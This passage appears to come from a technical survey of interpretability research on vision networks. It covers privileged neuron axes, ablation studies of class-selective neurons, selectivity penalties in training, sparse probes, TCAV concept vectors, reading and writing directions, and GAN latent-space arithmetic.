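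In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared axes make a network better at its task. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. In every layer they tested, the matching networks were more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. But the similarity measure they used also depends on the overall geometry of the activations. A network trained to score badly on it may have lost useful geometry as well as the reference network's axes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the axes.

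Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a mathematical reason why networks would converge on the same axes. They consider two networks whose activations are related by a linear map plus a constant, both before and after an activation function. A ReLU puts a kink in the network's response where a neuron's input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove a kink. If the later layer depends on that kink, the other network must have a matching neuron with a kink in the same place. They call a neuron "used" if its input crosses zero on the data and the next layer receives its output.

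Let d be the number of neurons in the layer, and m the smallest number of them that any network of that architecture could use to solve the task. Then at least m/d of the first network's neurons must have an exact counterpart in the other network, up to a change of scale. If a task needed at least 200 of a layer's 256 neurons, at least 78% would have to match. Real networks are never related by an exact linear map, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions. The guarantee is weak for networks much wider than their task requires, and m is hard to find because it is a minimum over all possible networks of that architecture. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the matching neurons correspond to anything people could name.

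Brains may share some of these axes. Khosla and Williams compared four ImageNet networks with brain scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs. When they predicted the scans with linear regression, which ignores the choice of axes, the networks seemed to fit three visual pathways similarly. Soft matching, which is sensitive to axes, distinguished the pathways, and the networks best fitted the ventral stream, which is associated with recognising objects. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) reached the same result with another axis-sensitive measure. A conference abstract by Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extends the claim to several brain systems and reports axes shared between individuals, between networks, and between networks and brains. However,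 each measurement in a scan covers a small block of tissue containing a great many cells, so a match with an artificial neuron is not a match between two single neurons.

### A special basis can still hold distributed concepts

None of this shows that each concept has its own neuron, because neurons could do far better than rotated axes in a test like Bau's even if every concept were spread over several neurons. For example, if each concept in a layer of 256 neurons were spread equally over four of them, its direction would have a weight of 1/2 on each of those four and zero on the rest. Each of the four neurons would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the concept's direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.06, and the best of 256 random directions would usually stay below 0.2.

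Bau and colleagues noted that a concept often aligns with a combination of several neurons. Khosla and Williams add that most neurons in hidden layers seem to have no meaning that people can recognise, although they still matter to the network's performance. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions and found that some recur across architectures and training tasks, including some that encode semantic properties. These shared dimensions are directions that need not be single neurons.

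The basis that the activation function privileges may not be the one that separates a network's functions. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They then chose two tasks and looked for two groups of neurons, one for each task, whose removal would impair only that task. They scored how cleanly the tasks separated, with zero meaning no separation. In networks that used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, groups of neurons scored 0.59. In networks that used tanh, which squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1, they scored 0.00, and an extensive search for better groups raised the score only to 0.08. After a learned rotation, the tanh networks scored 0.37. Tanh acts on each coordinate separately, so it also privileges the neuron axes, but the two tasks separated better along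 other directions.

Saha and colleagues report a similar pattern in image models trained by others. The same neurons contribute to an image's content and to its artistic style, but a learned linear map separates the two into different groups of directions. They tested this by checking whether an image's nearest neighbours within each group shared its content or its style. This is evidence that content and style can be read separately, but it doesn't show that the models use them separately.

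## Does a classifier depend on its concept neurons?

In 2018, two groups used ablation to test how much image classifiers depend on individual neurons and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. One found that neurons highly selective for a single class mattered no more than other neurons. The other found that removing one neuron could lower accuracy on one kind of scene by 50 percentage points.

### Class selectivity and overall performance

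Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured each neuron's preference with an index adapted from neuroscience. They averaged the neuron's activation over the test images of each class. If μ_max is the highest of these averages and μ_rest is the average activation across all the other classes, then

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

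A neuron whose activation averages 3 on ships and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

They studied three networks: a small one with two hidden layers trained on MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) changed on test images. They then ranked the neurons by selectivity and by this change in loss, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite.

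In the MNIST network, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective neurons had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Combining neurons from different layers may also have contributed, because in deeper layers selectivity was higher and removing neurons did less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective neurons also did no more harm than removing others.

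Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective neurons might even harm a network, and that methods that explain networks through such neurons could be misleading. They also noted that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, so their result might not apply to neurons that detect features such as snow or fur.

### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy on each class separately. One neuron in the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over all 365 scene classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the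 neurons in conv5, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Any ablation will seem to have a large effect if it is judged by the worst-affected of 365 classes, because some class will always do badly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, removed one of the new directions, and rotated back. This hurt the worst-affected class less than removing a neuron did, so searching through many classes does not fully explain the damage.

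They also confirmed the earlier finding that the more selective a neuron was, the less its removal reduced overall accuracy. But removing a more selective neuron did more damage to the class it affected most. A neuron's IoU with its best-matching concept also predicted this damage, though less strongly.

In their 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues applied the same approach to groups of neurons. For each class, they ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's balanced accuracy at telling that class from all others. They ranked the neurons on training images, then used separate images to measure the same accuracy with groups of neurons removed. They never retrained the network.

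For "ski resort", they went beyond the four snow, mountain, house and tree neurons and removed larger groups as well:

| Neurons removed | Ski resort against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy makes the loss look smaller than it is. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises about 7%. Removing 4% of the layer's neurons nearly eliminates the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but leaves its overall accuracy almost unchanged.

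The other classes behaved similarly. On average, removing the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced balanced accuracy on it to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%. So a small group of neurons in this layer is both necessary and nearly sufficient for telling one class from the rest. But Bau and colleagues chose these neurons by how much removing them reduced accuracy, not by their concept labels, so the experiment doesn't show that all 20 match a concept. It also doesn't show that any single neuron is indispensable, because they removed all 20 together.

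Bau and colleagues found further evidence in adversarial attacks, which don't require removing any neurons. An adversarial attack changes the network's answer by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. Activation fell in the snow, mountain, house and tree neurons, and rose in neurons for beds, heads and sofas where the picture contained none. Across 1,000 attacked images, the neurons that changed most were the ones that ablation had identified as important for the original class and the false one. The attacks could have worked through any of the layer's neurons, so this result supports the view that the network's decisions depend on these few.

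### How both findings can be true

Overall accuracy changes little partly because it averages over 365 equally common classes. Losing 23 points on youth hostels lowers it by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Even if the network misclassified every image in one class, the average would fall by at most about 0.27 points.

This also helps explain why selective neurons can seem less important than others. Removing a neuron that serves one class can harm only that class, while removing one that serves fifty can harm each of them slightly and do more damage in total. A low score for overall importance may therefore mean only that a neuron has a narrow role.

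But averaging is a weaker explanation for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. A loss of 23 points on one class would lower the average by 2.3 points, a much more noticeable drop. Zhou and colleagues tested only networks with 365 or 1,000 classes, so their experiment does not establish what happened in the smaller networks.

The two groups also measured different properties. Suppose a CIFAR-10 neuron responds equally to cats, dogs, deer and horses and not at all to the other six classes. It might detect fur perfectly, but its average response to the nine classes other than its top one is 1/3 of its response to the top class, so its class selectivity is only (1 − 1/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 0.5. A neuron that responds only to a pattern found in certain cats could score 1, though it would be useful for far fewer images.

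Different classes in VGG-16 do seem to share concept neurons. Bau and colleagues found that neurons among the four most important for many classes matched concepts better than neurons that were important for one class or none. A snow neuron, for example, could help identify both glaciers and ski resorts. A search for neurons that strongly prefer one class can therefore miss some of the clearest concept detectors.

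The difference between classes and concepts cannot explain everything either. Morcos and colleagues repeated their analysis with mutual information, which also credits neurons that carry information about several classes, and it predicted overall damage no better. Their data support only the claim that neither measure identifies the neurons that matter most for a network's overall performance. They do not show that a network can do without its selective neurons, because the study did not measure what happened to each class.

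### Training networks without selective neurons

Ablation reveals what happens when a trained network loses a neuron that it learned to use. It cannot establish whether the network needed to learn such a neuron in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing the training objective to

loss = classification error − α × (average class selectivity).

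They averaged selectivity over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, which has to be selective. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and at zero the network trains normally. They trained 20 networks at each setting of α. The designs were a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and a ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG-16, both trained on CIFAR-10.

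| Network | Selectivity in normal training | Selectivity with penalty | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 (α = −1) | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 (α = −3) | No reliable difference |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About 2 points lower |
| Similar to VGG-16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| Similar to VGG-16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About 1 point lower |

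In ResNet18, penalizing selectivity improved accuracy at every α from −0.1 to −2.5 and did increasing harm only beyond −3.5. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all three designs, even at the smallest value tested. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5, and ResNet20 lost 5 points at an α of only 0.7. Some of ResNet20's neurons had stopped responding to any image, but accuracy still collapsed with a modified ReLU that prevents this.

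A network could satisfy the penalty by lowering its neurons' selectivity index without making them any worse at separating classes. If a neuron averages 1 on ships and 0 on everything else, its index is 1. Adding 9 to all its activations changes the averages to 10 and 9 and lowers the index to about 0.05, but the neuron still separates ships from other things equally well. However, Leavitt and Morcos found that the penalty also reduced the share of a neuron's most activating images that came from their most common class. Adding a constant can't explain this, because it doesn't change which images activate the neuron most.

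The network might also have moved its selectivity from the neurons to other directions. To check this, the researchers searched each layer for the rotation that made its coordinates most selective. In all but the last two convolutional layers, the maximum selectivity fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had removed selectivity rather than just moving it. In those two layers, the maximum was about the same at every penalty strength, which suggests that class-selective directions remained available close to the output even when individual neurons had become less selective.

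Penalising selectivity in only some of the layers gave similar results. In ResNet18, a penalty on the first three layers improved accuracy, while a penalty on the last three improved it by less than half a point, and only over a narrow range. In ResNet20, the penalty had little or no effect in the first three layers but lowered accuracy in the last three. So selectivity seems more useful near the output, which is also where Network Dissection finds most object detectors.

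The experiment provides good evidence that networks can classify images about equally well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn. It is less direct evidence about concept neurons, because Leavitt and Morcos did not check which concepts the remaining neurons matched. The strongest penalties probably removed many concept neurons. A CIFAR-10 neuron that responded to wheels, and hence equally to cars and trucks, would have a selectivity of 0.8, and a network with an average of 0.01 can contain few such neurons. But a normally trained network may still depend on its wheel neurons, even if one trained with a selectivity penalty can classify images without them.

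### Selective neurons early in training

It is puzzling that networks learn so much selectivity if they can manage without it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked the selectivity of neurons in a ResNet-50 over 90 epochs of training on ImageNet, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the network's modules, which are successive groups of layers. Over the next few epochs it fell and settled at a lower level in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last.

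To see when selectivity mattered, they applied a strong penalty on it (α = −20) in the first three modules. When the penalty began at the start of training, the network learned considerably less well and did not recover as long as the penalty continued. When it began after five epochs, accuracy was almost the same as without it. Starting after one epoch gave similar results, so selectivity seems to matter only during the first epoch.

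Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons offer a crude shortcut early in training. Early and late layers respond to images in very similar ways at that point, so later layers may simply pass on whatever class information the early ones have found. Much of the selectivity in the early layers of a trained network would then be left over from the beginning of training. This explanation is speculative. Early selectivity helps but is not essential, since a network penalized for selectivity during only the first four epochs caught up by about epoch 20. Rewarding selectivity during the early epochs did not help.

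Their ablations also help explain the disagreement of 2018. In the first three modules, removing the most selective neurons first did less damage than removing neurons in random order, throughout training. In the last module, removing the selective neurons first did more damage. The negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues reported came mainly from early layers, whereas the bed neuron and the ski-resort neurons are in the last convolutional layers of their networks. Depth doesn't explain the whole disagreement, though, because Morcos and colleagues found no relationship in later layers when they removed neurons one at a time.

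### What removing a neuron cannot show

If removing a single neuron has little effect, that is only weak evidence that the network does not use what the neuron represents, because other neurons may supply the same information. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues in which single ablations suggested that selectivity did not matter, while ablations of whole groups suggested that it helped. In the scene-trained AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five neurons most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference.

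Redundancy depends partly on training. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout in conv5, which switches off a random half of the layer's neurons at each training step. Removing one neuron from this layer then did far less damage to accuracy on any class, and fewer neurons matched a concept. The network still recognised scenes, with accuracy about 2 points lower, but the information was spread more widely across the layer.

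Ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's importance. If a neuron is always active, setting it to zero gives the next layer an input it never received in training, and some of the errors may come from that unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with their averages did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that many neurons after a ReLU output zero on most images. If a neuron outputs 10 on one image in twenty and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.5, and fixing it at that value gives the next layer a weak false signal on every image.

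Removing many neurons at once makes this problem worse. When Bau and colleagues kept 20 neurons and set the other 492 to zero, they produced a pattern of activations that no photograph would cause. The network could still pick out ski resorts in this state, which is impressive. Its 2.1% accuracy over all classes is harder to interpret, because the unnatural activations may have caused some of the errors.

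A loss of accuracy after removing the "snow" neuron does not prove that the network was using it to detect snow, since the neuron may also respond to other things. Leavitt and Morcos propose a more demanding test in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). If a network relies on single neurons for a feature such as curves, removing the neurons most selective for curves should reduce accuracy the most, and the loss should occur on images that contain round objects. If it relies on a combination of neurons instead, removing the direction that represents curves should reduce accuracy more than removing any one neuron. Zhou and colleagues compared neurons only with random directions, which is a much weaker comparison than using a direction chosen to represent the same concept.

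## How many neurons does it take to represent a concept?

To compare a neuron with a direction chosen for the same concept, researchers usually find the direction by training a linear probe. The probe gives each neuron in a layer a weight and adds up the weighted activations to predict whether the concept is present. Researchers can measure how many neurons it takes to detect the concept by limiting how many may have a non-zero weight.

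### The best neuron against all of them

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) made this comparison on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using concepts from Broden, the image collection behind Network Dissection. They tested segmentation, in which a probe marks the pixels that belong to a concept, on the 682 concepts that had the necessary labels. They tested classification, in which a probe decides whether a concept appears anywhere in the image, on 1,189 concepts.

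For segmentation, they kept Network Dissection's threshold T_k, which only the top 0.5% of neuron k's activations exceed. At each position, the probe computes

M = σ(Σ w_k · [A_k > T_k]).

The bracket equals 1 if the neuron's activation A_k exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise, w_k is the learned weight, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The position counts as part of the concept if M exceeds ½. For classification, the probe uses no threshold and averages each neuron's activation over the whole grid before weighting it. In both tasks, Fong and Vedaldi chose the best neuron and fitted the weights on one set of images, then measured the results on another.

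The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination of all neurons did at least as well as the best single one.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

In segmentation, combinations of neurons scored two to four times as high as single neurons in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as high in networks trained without labels. In conv5 classification, the best single neuron scored higher than the combination on 133 concepts, 103 of which had at most 20 training examples. A lack of data was the usual reason combinations did worse, so these results are poor evidence that a concept has its own neuron.

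The threshold probably accounts for part of the segmentation gain. Each neuron exceeds its threshold at only 0.5% of positions, so covering a colour that filled a tenth of all pixels would take at least 20 neurons, even if each matched perfectly. Some pictures of a concept also contain no activation above the best neuron's threshold, so the neuron scores zero on them. The classification probe has no threshold, yet combinations still matched or beat the best neuron for 88.1% of concepts in conv5, which is better evidence than the segmentation gain that single neurons leave out information about the concept.

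### Accuracy against the number of neurons

A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons. Researchers train one for each of several values of k and plot accuracy against k. Finding the best set is hard because there are nearly 3 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 10 neurons from 256. Fong and Vedaldi trained a probe on all the neurons, kept the k neurons with the largest absolute weights, and retrained on those. Gurnee and colleagues removed neurons in stages and retrained after each stage. For small k, they also used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among neurons that passed an initial filter.

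Suppose four neurons each average 1 higher when a concept is present, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. If half the images contain the concept, a probe is right 69% of the time using one neuron, 76% using two, and 84% using all four. Adding more neurons doesn't help, so the curve flattens at k = 4. If a single neuron instead averaged 2 higher with the same noise, the curve would start at 84% and stay there. A curve that stays near 50% means a linear probe cannot detect the concept from the layer, though a more complicated classifier might.

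In AlexNet's conv5, which has 256 neurons, classification accuracy levelled off by about 50 neurons for most kinds of concept and by about 15 for scenes. Segmentation performance peaked at 8 neurons for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The threshold may explain why segmenting colours took so many neurons. Performance on materials and parts fell beyond 8 neurons, although adding neurons doesn't remove information. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the fall to less stable training with more weights, so part of the curve's shape comes from the probe rather than the network.

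Gurnee and colleagues used k-sparse probes to look for over 100 properties of text in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many properties required a combination of polysemantic neurons. In middle layers, some broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code, each seemed to have a dedicated neuron. Larger models represented a property with fewer neurons on average, but this varied between properties.

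The curve shows how many neurons are enough to read a concept, which may be far fewer than the number that encode it. If the 37 neurons that match "airplane" in a ResNet all held the same information, one would work as well as all of them, and the curve would be flat from k = 1. A flat curve therefore does not show that only one neuron encodes the concept.

When a probe uses a single neuron (k = 1), Gurnee and colleagues take high recall with low precision (few misses but many false alarms) as a sign that the neuron is polysemantic or represents something more general than the target concept. High precision with low recall suggests that it represents something more specific, such as French nouns rather than French in general.

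### How many concepts share a neuron?

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts had the same best neuron. In conv1, about 15% of the neurons were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. Some sharing was unavoidable because conv1 has only 64 neurons, which means an average of nearly 11 concepts per neuron in segmentation and nearly 19 in classification. The best neuron for a concept may also still represent it poorly, and in most layers many neurons were not the best for any concept. Neuron 66 in conv5, which responds to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses, is one of the clearer examples of sharing. Gurnee and colleagues would probably call it faceted rather than polysemantic, since the three have an obvious feature in common.

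Neuroscientists call a neuron that responds to only one concept a "grandmother cell". Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for such neurons in TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables. They gave it records from a hospital emergency department and used diagnosis codes as concepts. For each code, they ranked the neurons by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether the patient has that diagnosis. They then calculated

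surprisal = −log(share of neurons that rank at least as high)

and defined a neuron's selectivity for a code as its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes. A neuron associated with only one code would score close to 1. The highest score was 0.73, and the most selective strong associations were statistically significant in only two of the four prediction tasks. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells.

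In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) repeated the search on a newer version of TabPFN. They left out codes with fewer than 100 cases and shuffled the diagnoses among patients to see what scores would occur by chance. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly associated with a code and selective for it. Congenital malformations and transport accidents, the significant matches in the first study, are not among the best matches in the second. The earlier matches may have occurred because those codes were rare, but the model and the measures also changed between the studies.

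In the second study, sparse probes missed the most selective neuron-code pairs. This makes sense because a sparse probe selects the neurons that best predict a concept, whether or not they also predict others. So even a concept that can be predicted from a single neuron may share that neuron with other concepts. TabPFN is not an image model, and both studies measured only association, so they provide no direct evidence about how image classifiers represent or use concepts.

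### Does the network use what a probe reads?

The main objection to probes is that they can find information that the network ignores. For example, a probe could detect stripes using a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. A probe can also find a pattern that fits its training examples only by chance. Testing on new images, limiting the number of neurons and comparing the result with shuffled labels all help to rule this out.

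These controls cannot show that the probe has learned the intended concept. A probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random words may learn to detect people in general. If all its examples are people's names, it cannot learn to distinguish politicians from anything else political. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend negative examples that separate the concept from its likely correlates. Even with perfect examples, a probe would not show that the network uses the concept.

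Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tried to address this by measuring how a network's output changes along the direction that a probe finds. In their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a user supplies pictures of a concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. A linear probe learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one.

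Let a be the layer's activations for an image, and h_k(a) the score that the rest of the network then gives to class k. The directional derivative

S = ∇h_k(a) · v

is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move a very small distance along v. The TCAV score is the share of class k's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for "striped" in 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. Only the sign of S matters, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

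TCAV will produce a vector even from two random sets of pictures, because its probe has a separate weight for every position in every channel. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, that would be 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 weights. With far more weights than pictures, a linear probe can separate almost any two sets. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the probe many times, typically 500, each time against a different set of random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. In every layer where the vectors passed, "striped" was the most important texture for zebras.

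A small effect can pass the test. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.2 between them, an average score of 0.53 would be significant. The vector may also represent something other than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the vector had captured suits or ties.

Kim et al. also tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on the picture they could check. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then removed the captions and measured how well each network classified the pictures. The networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers they relied on it more as the captions became less reliable. TCAV scores followed the same pattern. By contrast, people shown saliency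 maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is evidence that TCAV can detect whether a network uses a concept, but it comes from a simple case with only three classes, where the picture and the caption are easy to separate. TCAV also relies on a derivative, which describes only the effect of very small changes, so adding or removing the concept entirely is a stronger test.

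### Reading a concept and writing it

TCAV takes the direction that best reads a concept and measures what happens when the activations move along it. But as the two-neuron drawing of "tree" and "striped" showed, the network may write the concept along a different direction. If we leave out the division by √2, the activations in that drawing are

c(1,0) + d(1,1),

where c is the strength of "tree" and d the strength of "striped". The vector (1,−1) recovers c exactly, although the network writes it along (1,0), and (0,1) recovers d, although the network writes it along (1,1).

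Suppose a class's score is neuron 1 minus neuron 2. The score then equals c, and stripes have no effect on it, so the derivative along (1,1), where the network writes stripes, is correctly zero. But a probe trained to read stripes would find (0,1), and the derivative along that direction is −1 for every image. The TCAV score would be 0, as if stripes always lowered the class's score. The t-test would not catch this error, because every run would give the same result.

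In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) propose estimating the writing direction as the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. To test this, they made pairs of images that differed only in one concept, by adding timestamps to photographs of skin, brightening X-rays of hands, and changing body parts on computer-generated birds. The difference in activations within each pair shows how the concept changes the layer. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the difference of averages was closer to this true direction than the probe's weights were, but the probe was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. This matches the two-neuron example, since a probe's weights also have to cancel out other things that vary between images.

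Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, estimate both directions together, without labels. Write w for the vector that reads a concept and s for the one that writes it. They scale the vectors so that w · s = 1, and training pushes each w towards a right angle with the writing vectors of all other concepts. In the example, (1,−1) and (1,0) meet these conditions for "tree". To change a concept's strength to t, one measures its current strength with w and makes the change along s:

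new activations = a + (t − w · a)s.

If c = 1 and d = 2, the activations are (3,2). Removing the tree this way gives (2,2), and the stripes still have a strength of 2. If we instead remove everything along the reading direction (1,−1), we get (2.5,2.5), which removes the tree but increases the stripes to 2.5. Removing a direction found by a probe can therefore change other concepts, and any change in the network's output may come from those concepts.

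Doumanoglou and colleagues report that their method recovers the correct pairs in synthetic data, where the correct answers are known. In real networks, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether images generated to activate a layer strongly along the writing direction also activate the matching reading direction.

### Concepts that often occur together

The difference of averages also has a weakness, because it picks up other features that tend to appear with the concept. Suppose pictures with a tree of strength 1 also have stripes that are 0.5 stronger, on average, than pictures without a tree. The difference of averages is then (1,0) + 0.5(1,1) = (1.5,0.5), which combines the tree direction (1,0) with some of the stripe direction (1,1).

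Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this kind of overlap in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. Neckties and beards often occur together because both are more common in pictures of men, and their estimated vectors point in similar directions. The researchers therefore fit all the vectors together by minimising

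loss = error in fitting each concept + α × (sum of squared cosine similarities between different concepts).

The second term pushes the vectors towards right angles with each other. For a VGG-16, values of α from 0.0001 to 1 produced vectors at right angles that also separated images slightly better than before, on average. With much larger values, the vectors stopped matching their concepts. In a run that started from vectors already fitted to their concepts, separation improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young", so individual concepts can get worse even when the average improves.

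To test whether the new vectors control concepts more precisely, Erogullari and colleagues used a diffusion autoencoder, an image generator with an encoder. In their examples, moving along the original necktie vector also added moustaches and glasses, while the new vector added a necktie with less effect on other features. They also trained a classifier to recognise blond hair after adding timestamps to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and it learned to rely on the timestamp. A white box appeared in half the pictures with a timestamp and in 10% of those without. Removing the original timestamp vector reduced the classifier's reliance on timestamps only slightly and made it much worse on ordinary pictures. After they removed the new vector instead, it performed well on ordinary pictures and on pictures that all had a timestamp.

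These results show that vectors at right angles can be more useful for changing one concept at a time. The training objective imposes the right angles, so the results do not show that the network itself writes concepts this way. In the two-neuron example, the writing directions (1,0) and (1,1) are 45 degrees apart, so no pair of vectors at right angles can match both. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a right angle only between one concept's reading vector and another's writing vector.

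### Does one direction work for every image?

All these methods assign each concept a single vector, or a single pair. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, tested this assumption by fitting a separate vector to each image. Their method takes a mask marking the concept's pixels and learns one weight per channel so that the weighted sum of the channels matches the mask as closely as possible. They then group each concept's vectors into clusters.

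Across three data sets and six networks, Mikriukov and colleagues found that the vectors for a concept often split into groups or overlapped with those for other concepts. The vectors for "car", for example, could form separate groups for nearby and distant cars. In an early layer of DETR, an object detector, some vectors for cars, buses and trucks fell into the same region. A probe trained on many images can miss this structure, and Mikriukov and colleagues report that 50 to 100 images are enough to average out the smaller groups.

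But the vectors can differ between images even if the network represents the concept in the same way, because each vector has to separate the concept from the background of one particular picture. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 alone can mark the tree if the picture has no stripes. If the background is striped, the vector has to be closer to (1,−1), although the network represents "tree" along (1,0) in both cases. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors capture the background as well as the concept, and consider this useful for detecting when a network relies on the background. Pairs of pictures like those of Pahde and colleagues would allow a cleaner comparison of how a network represents a concept in different images, because both pictures in a pair have the same background.

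## How do directions in a GAN's latent space control what an image shows?

To test what a direction controls, we can move a latent code along it and look at the image the generator produces. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) did this with DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN whose latent code had 100 numbers. They borrowed the idea from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

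An example reproduced in the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) starts with the latent code for a man with glasses, subtracts the code for a man without glasses, and adds the code for a woman without glasses. The result is an image of a woman with glasses. Each code was the average of three, because single codes gave unstable results. A code also determines pose, hair and background, so the difference between two single codes includes any differences in those features too. If these other differences are random, averaging three codes shrinks them by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, without shrinking the difference due to glasses.

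A generator is a continuous function, so its pictures change smoothly with the code. More surprisingly, the same difference vector adds glasses to faces that weren't used to compute it. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the arithmetic with smiles and hair in a Progressive GAN, a later design that produces much sharper faces. But we can't tell from a few successful pictures how often the arithmetic fails or what else it changes.

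### Finding a direction with a classifier

In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), Shen, Gu and colleagues replaced hand-picked examples with an automatic procedure called InterFaceGAN. They used a Progressive GAN to generate 500,000 faces from random codes in its input space, Z. Each code is 512 independent draws from a standard Gaussian. A separate network, trained on labelled celebrity photographs, then scored each face for smile, age, gender, glasses and pose.

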